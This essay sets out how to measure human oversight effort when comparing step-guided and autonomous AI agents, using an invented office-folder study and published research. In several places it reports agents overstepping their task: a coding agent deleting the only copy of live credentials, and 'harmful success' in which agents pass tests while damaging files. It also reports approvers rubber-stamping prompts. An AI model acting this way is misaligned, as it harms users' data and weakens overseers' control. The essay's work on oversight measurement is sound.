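# Matching human effort when comparing step-guided and autonomous AI agents

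## Step-guided and autonomous agents, and the labour that separates them

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by acting on a computer, for example by opening files, running commands or filling in web forms. A step-guided agent pauses at set points in a task and continues only after a person approves, corrects or redirects it. An autonomous agent completes the task without any human decisions after the initial instruction.

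The case for step-guided agents is that a person can stop a damaging action before it happens. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the EU AI Act also relies on human oversight as a main safeguard. But supervising a step-guided agent takes time and attention that an autonomous agent does not require. A fair comparison therefore has to measure this labour as well as the damage each agent does, and then hold the labour equal, put a price on it or vary it on purpose.

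### Agents, actions and checkpoints

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language, issues a sequence of tool calls and then stops. Each tool call is one action, a single request to the machine such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), an edit to a file or a request over the network. Agents that work through the screen instead run a loop in which they take in a screenshot, send a command that moves the mouse or types some text, and then look again. The benchmark in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) runs agents of this kind on a desktop inside a virtual machine. One shell command can rename a file or delete a whole folder, so the number of actions is only a rough measure of how much an agent did.

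A checkpoint is a point where the agent stops and waits for a human decision, and the approver is the person who makes it. The approver is often the user, who must do their own work and oversee the agent at the same time, as Mitchell and colleagues observe. Human effort means all the human work that a way of running the agent uses before, during and after the run. Approvals are the most visible part, but human effort also includes writing the instruction and cleaning up afterwards.

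Step-guided and autonomous agents sit at two ends of a range, which *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) divides into three. A person *in* the loop approves every consequential action before it runs. A person *on* the loop watches alerts and steps in for exceptions. With the person *out* of the loop, the agent acts alone apart from occasional guidance. In the public collection of agent set-ups that the paper examines, 36% include human approval, mostly for actions that destroy something, touch a live system, spend money or reach the outside world. An agent that asks for approval only before deleting something is still step-guided, but with few checkpoints.

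Two cases are hard to classify under these definitions. In the first, the approver clicks "yes" to everything without reading it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats such an agent as more autonomous in fact than its settings indicate, which seems right. For a comparison of labour, this case combines the drawbacks of both arrangements, because the approver spends the time and the agent still runs unchecked. In the second case, another AI model reviews the agent's actions. The run is autonomous by the definition above, however careful the review, because no person decides anything.

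### Why the comparison matters now

Current products let the user choose between the modes from a menu or a settings file. According to Anthropic's documentation, the coding agent Claude Code asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network requests in Manual mode, and skips nearly all prompts in a bypass mode. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar choice for its coding agent Codex, where an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask, and the user can set it to "never".

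Agents that operate a browser or a desktop offer the same choice. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome has a mode that asks before each action and another that never pauses. Google requires developers who build on its Gemini computer-use model to get the user's confirmation for actions marked as risky, but not for other actions.

Default settings are moving towards autonomy. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans started in auto mode, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. One reason given in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A run can still begin autonomous and end step-guided, because Claude Code goes back to manual approvals after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes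 to live systems themselves.

Approving an agent's every action is hard to sustain, for reasons that aren't specific to one product. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also say that doing the job properly requires the approver to judge each step as an expert in the task, keep the agent's plan in mind and remember what the agent has already done. An organisation deciding whether to keep asking this of its staff needs to know how much harm the approvals prevent and how much labour they require.

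### Harmful side effects

A harmful side effect is unrequested damage that an agent causes while pursuing its goal. In an example from Qu and colleagues, a user casually asks a coding agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to a project, and the fifth is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files, including the credentials, and the run still passed the test for a completed tidy-up.

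Researchers define harm differently. Qu and colleagues count an action as harmful if the request does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something on the machine or reads from a listed sensitive location. This includes actions that do no damage, such as creating an unwanted scratch file. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* counts an action as harmful if it breaks ordinary acceptable-use policies or compromises security, privacy or data integrity. A comparison can use either definition, provided that it applies the same one to both agents.

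Harm that "nobody asked for" can still come from a plausible reading of the task. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats such harm as unintended if the user did not explicitly request it. In one example, a user wants one file appended to another and adds that running the script a second time should not append the same content again. The agent meets this condition by emptying the source file, which the user never requested, though the wording allowed it. The test for the task passes and a separate test finds the harm, a result the paper calls "harmful success".

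On their benchmark, leading agents completed 95.1% of tasks correctly on average, and 58.2% of all runs ended in harmful success. The benchmark contains only tasks on which some agent had already caused the harm in question while the researchers were building it, so the 58.2% is not an estimate of how often agents do damage in ordinary work. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) is closer to office work. It found that coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases on file-management tasks, though some of those changes may have been harmless.

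### An invented study

The following study is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A company tests an agent that tidies shared office folders by merging duplicates, renaming files, archiving old material and deleting what looks stale. The company randomly assigns tasks to two arms (experimental conditions), with 200 tasks per arm and 20 actions per task. The agent runs autonomously in arm A, while in arm B it waits for an approver's decision before every action.

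The outcome is harm that remains when the agent's work is handed over. A task with a deleted contract counts as harmed unless someone restores the contract before the handover, even if a colleague only discovers the loss a month later.

| Invented study | Arm A (autonomous) | Arm B (step-guided) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 | 200 |
| Actions per task | 20 | 20 |
| Tasks with harm at handover | 30 (15%) | 12 (6%) |
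| Approvals per task | 0 | 20 |
| Approver time per task | 0 | 20 × 9 seconds = 3 minutes |
| Approver time in all | 0 | 200 × 3 minutes = 10 hours |

The raw difference is 15 − 6 = 9 percentage points, or 18 fewer harmed tasks. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 200), about 3 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 to 15 points.

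Real approvers have produced similar figures. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people each approved or denied 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. They spent 142.1 seconds on average, or about 7.9 seconds per action, and blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. Arm B's approvers take 9 seconds, and their arm ends with 60% fewer harmed tasks than arm A. This similarity deserves limited weight because the share of actions blocked differs from the reduction in harmed tasks, and Yan's participants had nothing real to lose.

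### Three questions inside one difference

The 9-point gap between 15% and 6% bears on three separate questions, and the invented study as it stands answers only one of them. The gap alone does not prove that asking for approval at each step makes an agent safer.

A randomised comparison of the two arms as people would actually run them, including the labour, shows whether the guided package does less harm. In the invented study, it does. Yan's experiment likewise compared three permission designs as wholes, because they differed in several ways at once. It found that people who approved every action blocked about 20 points more overreach than people who wrote standing rules beforehand. Work on performance points the same way. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which people and agents working together did better than fully autonomous agents. A package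 comparison should also record whether the work got done, since an approver could prevent all harm by denying every action. Yan's approvers let through 94.1% of the actions the task required.

Qu and colleagues report the largest raw gap. Three coding agents with permissive settings took out-of-scope actions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent and the model. OpenHands, which tends to ask before it continues, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. With Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the rate was 27.7% in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks, slightly more than the others, so its lower rate did not come from doing less, although its figures leave out runs that timed out. But the four agents are different products and may differ in more than whether they ask. The benchmark measures the rate of out-of-scope actions, how many kinds occurred, how many were critical, and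 task completion, but not human time.

Arm B differs from arm A in two ways: a person intervened during the run, and a person worked for ten hours. To test whether the timing of the guidance or just the extra labour is responsible, an equal-effort comparison gives each arm the same human effort and compares the harm. Timing may matter because a deletion is easiest to deal with before it happens. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* also holds that placement matters, but for a different reason: users trust plausible-looking plans too readily, so the human checkpoint should fall on the irreversible step rather than a routine one. Alternatively, three minutes of human attention per task might have done as much good elsewhere, for instance in a third arm where someone checks the folder after an autonomous run and restores what is missing.

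Some evidence suggests that work done before the run can reduce harm too. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on 76 pairs of tasks that were identical except that one version included a passage stating what the agent was allowed to touch. The rate of out-of-scope actions was between 15.8% and 21.1% without the passage, depending on the model, and between 0.0% and 3.9% with it. Outside a laboratory, someone has to write that passage, and the time this takes is human effort, just as time spent on approvals is. It is uncertain how widely the result applies, because the effect for one model shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 when the researchers also varied other features of the tasks.

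To judge whether the reduction in harm is worth the labour, a researcher can put a monetary value on both the harm and the hours, or run an equal-outcome comparison, which measures how much human effort each arm needs to reach the same level of harm. In the invented study, ten hours of approvals reduced the number of harmed tasks by 18, which is about 33 minutes of approver time for each harmed task avoided. If the typical harm is a misfiled duplicate that takes two minutes to put back, the approvals take more time than they save. If it is the loss of the only copy of the company's credentials, 33 minutes is worth spending. Even then, the company has compared the approvals only with spending no time at all, and another use of the same ten hours might have prevented more harm.

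## Which human work counts as effort

So far the invented study has counted ten hours of approvals for arm B and no labour for arm A. Both figures leave out the work of whoever wrote the agent's instructions, whoever may have limited what it could access, and whoever will have to look for the missing contracts. To hold human effort equal between two arms, a researcher first needs a rule for which work counts.

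Work counts as human effort if a person does it and anyone running the agent the same way outside the study would also need a person to do it. This rule excludes the researchers' work on the study, such as scoring the harm or resetting the test machines. It includes work by people who never see the agent run, such as an administrator who sets its permissions.

Human work that is identical in both arms affects the ratio of effort between them but not the difference. Suppose describing each task takes two minutes in either arm, and approvals add three minutes in the step-guided arm. The difference is three minutes whether or not the study counts the descriptions. The ratio is 5 to 2 if it counts them and 3 to 0 if it does not, so the study can report "two and a half times the labour" only if it counts them.

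### Four forms of oversight work

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers about how they oversee coding agents and sorted the work into four forms.

A priori control is what the developer sets up before handing over any task, such as permission settings, a list of things the agent must never delete, or a standing file of instructions about the project. Some developers spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the default settings. Co-planning is working out with the agent how to do a particular task. Developers draft a plan with the agent, question it, split the task into small pieces, and sometimes write the crucial lines of code themselves.

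Real-time monitoring means following the agent's logs or reasoning while it works and stepping in when something goes wrong. It also includes decisions at checkpoints, although the agent's settings determine when these occur. Post hoc review means checking and correcting the finished output. The developers talked about this form most, and they did very different amounts of it. One read and approved every line of code, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

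The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the four-part division partly reflects their questions. The researchers present it as a way of organising the findings. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most tasks were small. The interviews are good evidence that these kinds of work exist, but they do not measure how long each takes.

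People also seem to swap one form of effort for another. Developers said they planned carefully so they would have less to review and repair later. Hardly any monitored the agent in real time, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because they had already split the tasks into pieces small enough to check at the end.

A study that counts only one form of effort can therefore make a shift in labour look like a saving. For example, two developers might each spend 20 minutes on the same task. One plans for 15 minutes, leaves the agent alone and reviews for 5. The other plans for 1 minute, approves actions for 5 and reviews for 14. Counting only work during the run gives 0 minutes against 5, as if the first developer's method took no effort. Counting only review gives 5 against 14. Counting only approvals can favour the autonomous agent, whose user may spend a long time reading the result,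 while counting only review can favour the step-guided one.

Corrections add review time that is easy to overlook. Developers told the interviewers that they had to review the code again after each fix, because the agent might have changed something else. If a full reading takes ten minutes and the agent needs three rounds of fixes, the four readings can take 40 minutes. Effort spent on abandoned runs also counts. One developer found that an agent rarely recovered once it had gone off course, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again.

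### What a step count leaves out

CowPilot is a browser extension that lets a person and an agent share a task on the web. In *COWPILOT*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so its accuracy doesn't show what agents can do now, but the way the researchers counted human work is still useful.

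| CowPilot with GPT-4o, average per task | Accuracy | Agent steps | Human steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 0.48 | 5.48 | 0 |
| Shared | 0.95 | 6.36 | 1.14 |
| Human only | 0.89 | 0 | 9.93 |

In the shared mode, people took 1.14 of 7.50 steps, or 15.2%. That is 89% fewer steps than they took when working alone, and accuracy was slightly higher. If human work is counted in steps, a small amount of it nearly doubled the agent's success rate.

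But people were also watching. CowPilot shows each proposed action for up to five seconds and then carries it out unless the person objects, and the veto is useful only if somebody looks at the proposal. With 6.36 agent steps per task, the veto windows add up to as much as 6.36 × 5 = 31.8 seconds. So the step count leaves out up to about 32 seconds of watching per task. The person's full time at the screen could be longer, because the model also needs time to produce each proposal and because a rejected proposal is not a step that the agent took. (CowPilot sits on the border of the definition of a step-guided agent, since it pauses for a person but treats silence as approval.)

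A later study with outside users, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026), recorded times. It had 20 people each do 20 web tasks with CowPilot, half set by the researchers and half of their own choosing. On the set tasks, people took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps per task. Their own actions lasted 23.9 seconds per task and the agent's lasted 93.1 seconds. The human effort was therefore the full 117 seconds if the person watched throughout, but closer to 24 seconds if they did something else while the agent worked.

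The logs don't show which is right, and the answer probably varied from person to person. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) found four styles of working with the agent, including a hands-off style in which users rarely intervened. A user who checked every step and found nothing wrong has the same intervention count, zero, as a user who left the room.

People sometimes do part of the task themselves as well as overseeing the agent. When Huq and colleagues (2025) replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the agent completed 4% of tasks alone and 81% in the shared mode, where people took an average of 4.15 of the 8.92 steps. This work counts as human effort, but a paper should report it separately from approvals. Otherwise, readers may credit oversight with successes that came from a person doing nearly half the steps.

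The people in the CowPilot test were three of the paper's authors, who knew the tool and didn't need the practice an outsider would. They also did the tasks in both modes, and they acknowledge that the order may have biased the comparison. Someone who has already watched the agent fail at a task knows where to step in, so 1.14 steps is probably a low estimate of what ordinary users would need with the same agent.

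### Simulated approvers

Some studies of human approval involve no humans. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built software that checks a robot's actions against a set of policies, and tested it in simulation. In one experiment, medium- and high-risk actions needed a person's approval, and a random draw stood in for the person's decision. The software blocked all unapproved requests with the approval gate in place and none without it.

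Another experiment removed the software's components one at a time. Without the "human override" component, the share of unauthorised actions that the system intercepted fell from 97.2% to 79.3%. No human oversaw the system in this experiment. Qin and colleagues state that their override experiment tests the gate and not human judgement, which they leave to a future user study. The drop of about 18 percentage points therefore doesn't measure how much safety human oversight adds, and the experiment doesn't show that oversight takes no time.

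An approver that decides at random is equally likely to approve harmful and harmless requests. If it approves half of all requests, it stops about half of the harmful ones, a detection rate of 50%, but it also stops about half of the useful ones. An employer would not accept a person who refused that much useful work. The effort entry for a run with a simulated approver should read "simulated, no person", because readers could take "0 minutes" to mean that the oversight would need no human time in real use.

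Researchers can still use simulation to help estimate labour, by counting how often an agent would stop and ask on a given set of tasks and multiplying that count by the time real approvers need for each stop. At the 7.9 seconds per action that Yan's participants took, 20 stops come to about 2.6 minutes. The harm prevented is harder to estimate by simulation because it depends on which actions people would refuse. Huq and colleagues (2025) plan to have a second language model play the user, which should be more realistic than a random draw, but a researcher would still have to compare its decisions with those of real users before trusting the result.

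### Rules and training that serve many tasks

An allow-rule states in advance what the agent may do without asking. Someone writes it once and it may serve hundreds of tasks, so its cost per task depends on how long it lasts. If *F* is the number of minutes spent once, *N* the number of tasks served before somebody has to redo the work, and *v* the minutes each task still needs, then

effort per task = *F*/*N* + *v*.

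Suppose an hour spent writing rules removes the need for approvals, so that *v* is zero. That hour comes to 18 seconds per task over 200 tasks, or 6 minutes per task over ten. If approvals would take 3 minutes per task, the rules save labour only if they are used for more than 60/3 = 20 tasks.

A ten-task experiment would make the rules appear to take twice as much effort as the approvals if it counted the whole hour against those ten tasks, and no effort if it ignored the hour. Reporting *F* and *N* separately is fairest, because readers can then substitute their own number of tasks. *N* is usually a forecast, and perhaps an optimistic one, since a developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described constantly maintaining and improving the file of standing instructions. That upkeep should be included in the total too.

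The person who benefits from the setup may not be the one who did it. Another of the developers used an agent that a different team had configured. The setup took none of the developer's time, but it did take the company's. A study can take either point of view, provided that it applies the same one to both arms and states which it is.

The same formula applies to training the approver. An hour spent learning to read an agent's permission prompts counts as effort because this way of running the agent requires it, and the hour is spread over all the tasks the approver goes on to supervise. The years the approver spent learning accounting or programming don't count as minutes, but the paper has to describe them as skill. One developer in the interviews shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before. They reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit".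 An experienced Go programmer might have caught more in the same time, and the two reviews would also differ in price and mental demand.

### Repairing the damage

Suppose each harmed task in the invented study takes 20 minutes to fix, including the time to find out what is missing. Arm A has 30 harmed tasks and needs 30 × 20 = 600 minutes, or 10 hours. Arm B has 12 and needs 240 minutes, or 4 hours. Total human labour is then 10 hours in arm A and 10 + 4 = 14 hours in arm B, so the gap shrinks from 10 hours to 4.

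There is a good case for counting repair as effort, because it is human work that the company pays for and that would not exist if the agent had run differently. Leaving it out makes an autonomous agent appear to need no human work, when it may only have moved that work from an approver to whoever finds the damage. Repair is also hard to separate from review in practice, since a developer who spots a mistake in the agent's output often corrects it immediately.

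There are also good reasons to treat repair as part of the harm. The company chooses how much effort to spend on approvals, but the amount of repair depends on how the run turns out, so a researcher who wants to give both arms the same effort budget can't fix the repair hours in advance. Counting repair as effort also rewards neglect, because a company that never restored its lost files would appear to use less labour than one that did.

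Whether repair counts as effort or harm should depend on the purpose of the comparison. Repair belongs under effort if the study measures the total labour each arm takes, but fits better under harm if the study fixes an effort budget beforehand. Either way, the study should report repair on its own line so that readers can move it to the other category.

A study must not count repair time as both harm and labour. Suppose the company values harm in hours so that it can compare the harm avoided with the labour. Arm B avoids 18 harmed tasks, which saves 18 × 20 minutes = 6 hours of repair.

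| Invented study: how the company counts repair | Extra labour in arm B | Repair time credited to arm B as harm avoided | Net result for arm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As effort only | 14 − 10 = 4 hours | 0 | costs 4 hours |
| As harm only | 10 − 0 = 10 hours | 6 hours | costs 4 hours |
| As both (wrong) | 14 − 10 = 4 hours | 6 hours | saves 2 hours |

Both correct methods give the same answer. The approvals take 4 hours more labour than they save, but they spare the company harm that repair cannot fix in 18 tasks, such as a missed deadline or a permanently lost file. They are worthwhile if avoiding that harm is worth more than 240/18, or about 13, minutes of labour per task. This figure is the 33 minutes the approvals take for each harmed task avoided, minus the 20 minutes of repair saved. Counting repair twice turns the 4 extra hours into a saving of 2, so the approvals seem worthwhile even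 if avoiding the remaining harm is worth nothing.

Health economists have a similar rule. The protocol for a Norwegian trial, *Occupational rehabilitation programs for musculoskeletal pain and common mental health disorders* (2014), plans two analyses. The first measures the benefit in days of sickness absence and leaves lost productivity out of the costs "to avoid double counting". The second measures the benefit in quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health) and includes lost productivity as a cost.

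Not everyone accepts the second choice. *An Introduction to the Main Types of Economic Evaluations* (2021) reports that many economists think quality-adjusted life years already capture the productivity gained from better health, while others disagree. Researchers studying agents also have to settle what their outcome measure includes. They can report repair hours beside a plain count of harmed tasks without counting anything twice, but a severity score based on how long the damage takes to fix already includes repair time.

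### An effort statement

Medical researchers have long had trouble describing treatments that consist of people's work. *Better reporting of interventions* (Hoffmann, Glasziou and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of 137 non-drug treatments, which found that only 39% were described adequately in the paper that reported them or its supporting material. It proposes a 12-item checklist called TIDieR, which covers, among other things, who provided the treatment, their expertise and training, how often and for how long they provided it, what changed during the study, and how far the treatment went as planned.

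The checklist applies to the comparison group too, and Hoffmann and colleagues say that "usual care" is not a sufficient description. "The agent ran autonomously" is also insufficient, because readers need to know what limits someone set beforehand and who looked at the result. One of the checklist's examples of a change worth reporting is from a trial in general practices, where research staff began helping to deliver the treatment because recruitment was slow. Similarly, a study of agents should report when its authors act as the users.

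Two further entries come from health economics, where *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022) lists 28 items that an economic evaluation should report. The first is the perspective, meaning whose costs the study counts, which would settle whether another team's setup work is included. The second is the time horizon, meaning how long the study counts costs. If a colleague discovers a lost contract a month after the handover, a study that stops counting after a week will leave out the repair and understate arm A's cost. CHEERS also lists how the researchers measured and valued the resources, which for agents means how they recorded and priced the minutes.

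A paper that compares agents could report all this in a short effort statement: who did the work, how many people there were, how skilled they were, how long they worked, what they did, and how they departed from the protocol. For CowPilot's shared mode with GPT-4o, the statement would be roughly: three of its authors, who were experts in the tool, took 1.14 steps per task and watched the rest, but the time they spent watching was not reported. A statement for the invented study might look like this, with staff numbers and other details added to complete the example.

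| Effort statement (invented study) | Arm A (autonomous) | Arm B (step-guided) |
|---|---|---|
| Who, and how many | No approvers; 3 office staff repaired damage | 5 office staff approved actions, 40 tasks each; the same 3 staff as in arm A repaired damage |
| How skilled | All knew the company's filing rules; no special training | Same as arm A |
| Work before the run | Same instructions and settings as arm B; time not counted | Same instructions and settings as arm A; time not counted |
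| Work during the run | None | 4,000 approvals × 9 seconds = 10 hours |
| Work after the run | No check before handover; repair of 30 tasks × 20 minutes = 10 hours | No check before handover; repair of 12 tasks × 20 minutes = 4 hours |
| Total counted | 10 hours | 14 hours |
| Whose labour, and until when | Company staff, up to three months after handover | Same as arm A |
| Departures from protocol | None | None; staff made all 4,000 planned approvals |

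## Measuring the approver's time

In the invented study, each approval counts as 9 seconds, but the measured time for the same approval can vary greatly depending on when timing starts and stops.

In a hypothetical approval, the agent's prompt appears at 0 seconds, while the approver is writing a report. The approver notices it at 40 seconds, reads until 52 seconds, approves the action, and resumes work on the report at 75 seconds. An episode like this could be timed in six ways.

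| Clock | What it covers | Seconds in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | From the prompt's appearance to the decision | 52 |
| Reading and deciding time | Active attention to the proposal, up to the decision | 12 |
| Correction time | Editing the proposal, redirecting the agent or doing the step by hand | 0 |
| Watching time | Following the agent when no decision is due | 0 |
| Waiting time | Time the approver can't use for anything else because the agent isn't ready | 0 |
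| Return time | From the decision until the approver is working on their own task again | 23 |

The approver spent 35 seconds on this approval, 12 reading and deciding and 23 getting back to work. A study should report the 12 seconds as approver time and the 23 seconds separately, because the two need different measurements. Neither the 52 seconds from prompt to decision nor the 75 seconds from prompt to resumed work measures the approver's labour. The 52 seconds are how long the agent's task stood still, which matters for speed, and the 75 seconds include 40 that the approver spent writing the report.

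Correction time is zero here only because the approver said yes, and a refusal can create more work. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. If timing stops at the refusal, it excludes the time the approver spends checking whether the agent is still within the limit.

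### The cost of an interruption

Psychologists call the return time the resumption lag. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) measured it in three experiments that repeatedly interrupted people with another task while they programmed a video recorder. The lag grew with the interruption's mental demand and, for interruptions of up to a minute, with its length. The paper's explanation is that people's memory of what they were about to do fades unless they can rehearse it, and a demanding interruption leaves little room for rehearsal. Two approvals that each take 12 seconds can therefore have different return times if one is a routine file rename and the other needs real thought.

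Field figures for how long programmers take to resume work are much larger. Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed 10,000 recorded sessions and found that programmers started coding within a minute in only 10% of them. Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted* puts the usual delay before a programmer edits code again at 10 to 15 minutes. Adding ten minutes to each of the invented study's 4,000 approvals would give an absurd 667 hours. The programming figures fit approvals poorly because a programming session may follow a meeting or a night's sleep rather than a short prompt, and a programmer who reads code before editing it is already working.

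Even a short return time matters when there are many approvals. If every approval in the invented study interrupted other work, and the approver needed 23 seconds to return to it, this would add 4,000 × 23 seconds, or 25.6 hours, to the 10 hours of reading and deciding. If the approver instead stayed with the agent for each whole task and returned to other work once afterward, the return time would be only 200 × 23 seconds, or 1.3 hours. But the approver would also have to wait between prompts, and 19 pauses of 10 seconds per task would add 10.6 hours. The invented study's total of 10 hours is correct only if the agent proposes each action immediately and the approvers have no other work to return to.

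A researcher can directly measure the time approvers lose to interruptions by giving them work of their own and timing it with and without prompts. Suppose a batch of invoices takes 60 minutes without prompts and 68 with them. If the approver spends 5 of the extra 8 minutes reading prompts and deciding, the other 3 are lost to interruptions. The method needs many prompts per person because it relies on total task time, one of the coarse measures that Monk and colleagues blame for some earlier failures to find any effect.

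### How to record each clock

An event log is the easiest record to collect. The agent's software stores when the prompt appeared and when the approver clicked, which gives the response time almost exactly. However, response time overstates reading time whenever the approver was busy elsewhere. For example, if an approver spends 40 seconds on other work and then 12 seconds reading the prompt, the log shows a response time of 52 seconds.

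Logging which window is in front comes closer to measuring attention. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged this for 27 people at their organisation over two weeks, along with keyboard and mouse activity and incoming message alerts. They still needed rules to interpret the log. They treated a switch to the email or messaging program as a response to an alert if it came within 15 seconds, and counted a task as resumed once the person had spent more than 15 seconds back in it.

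Under the first rule, the approver who noticed the prompt after 40 seconds would not count as having responded to it. Return time is even harder to measure, because the report may be in front again at 53 seconds while the approver needs until 75 seconds to find their place. A log of window focus alone would record about one second of return time instead of 23.

An idle cut-off stops the clock when the keyboard and mouse have been still for a set period. Reading requires neither, so a 10-second cut-off would trim a 12-second read, while a 5-minute cut-off could count most of a coffee break as working time. Since no single value is right, a study should report its totals under both a short and a long cut-off and check whether the comparison between arms changes.

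Screen recordings also show scrolling, opened files and half-typed corrections, but somebody has to watch them and mark the times. A motionless screen also looks the same whether the approver is reading or on the phone. Recording only a sample of approvals is a reasonable compromise. The researcher can measure what share of response time in the sample is active reading, then apply that share to the full event log.

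Self-report is the least reliable method, judging by research on reading and phone use. In *Measuring reading time*, schoolchildren reported reading 6.26 hours a week while an app logged 2.11, though the app may have missed some reading. Asking about a shorter period does not solve the problem. In *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity*, adolescents reported about 14 minutes of social media use per hour while logs showed six minutes.

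Self-reports also err in both directions. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites evidence that people underestimate their total phone use but overestimate their time on social media, so a researcher can't correct self-reports with a single factor. It also cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of self-reports came within 5% of the logged time.

Group averages can still be accurate. After a period of tracking, the 495 adolescents in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* reported an average of 1.63 hours of social media use, compared with 1.64 hours logged. Individual reports are less reliable. *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use* gives a mean correlation of 0.38 from a meta-analysis, so self-reports account for only about 14% (0.38²) of the variation in logged time. Self-reports might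 therefore be accurate enough to estimate an arm's total hours, but not to compare individual approvers. Even the totals could be misleading if approvers in one arm find the work more tedious and remember it as taking longer.

### Fast review and good review

Even an accurate record of the approver's time doesn't show how well they reviewed. Some of the best evidence on this comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, in which Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies of how people check a web-browsing agent's work. In the third, 12 employees of a large technology firm judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. Each checked four answers with the existing interface, which lists the agent's steps, and four with a new one that also lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Half of the answers were wrong.

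The study reports its results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that seconds and confidence ratings share one scale:

*g* = *J* × (*M*<sub>new</sub> − *M*<sub>old</sub>) / *s*

*M* is the average under each interface, and *s* is the standard deviation pooled across the two. *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples exaggerating such differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds with the new interface and 270.8 with the old one. The pooled standard deviation is 61.7 seconds, so the uncorrected standardized difference is −41.2/61.7 = −0.67. Multiplying by *J* (0.97) gives −0.65.

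| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds, when people found the error | 270.8 | 229.6 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Seconds, all answers | 232.9 | 221.3 | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), when people missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People made 48 judgements with each interface, and the accuracy figures amount to 35 correct with the old one and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that people found 13 of 24 errors with each interface. The two additional correct judgements came from right answers that somebody had wrongly rejected under the old interface. So people found errors faster with the new interface but did not find more of them, and they were more confident about the ones they missed.

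With only twelve participants, the study can't support a much stronger conclusion. The interval for the speed gain includes zero, so the gain could be due to chance. The identical detection rates don't prove that the interface has no effect on detection. If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval around that zero difference would extend about 28 percentage points either way, but judgements by the same person are not fully independent. The researchers also set a soft limit of five minutes per task, which probably cut short some of the slowest reviews.

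An earlier study in the same paper, also with 12 people, compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. With two of them, people took almost the same time, about 390 seconds per answer, but recognised 39% of the wrong answers with one and 52% with the other. Each design was tested on a different set of tasks, so the gap may partly reflect easier errors. These times are not comparable with those in the table because they include the time people spent explaining their judgement, whereas the later study stopped timing when people answered yes or no.

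Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant provides a larger example. People who wrote standing rules beforehand saw an average of 10.9 prompts, while people who reviewed every action saw 18. The rule writers spent longer on each prompt, about 9.0 seconds against 7.9, but were worse at detecting out-of-scope actions. They approved 66.8% of the ones they saw, against 40.3% for the other group. However, the rules determined which prompts people saw, so the two groups judged somewhat different mixes of actions.

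The standing rules took about half a minute to write, and the total time was only 13 seconds lower than with approval of every action, a difference that chance could explain.

Falling approval times are especially hard to interpret because the approver may have learned to read the prompts faster or may have stopped reading them. Either change can cut an approval from 12 seconds to 4. Approval fatigue can also shorten approval times, as practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

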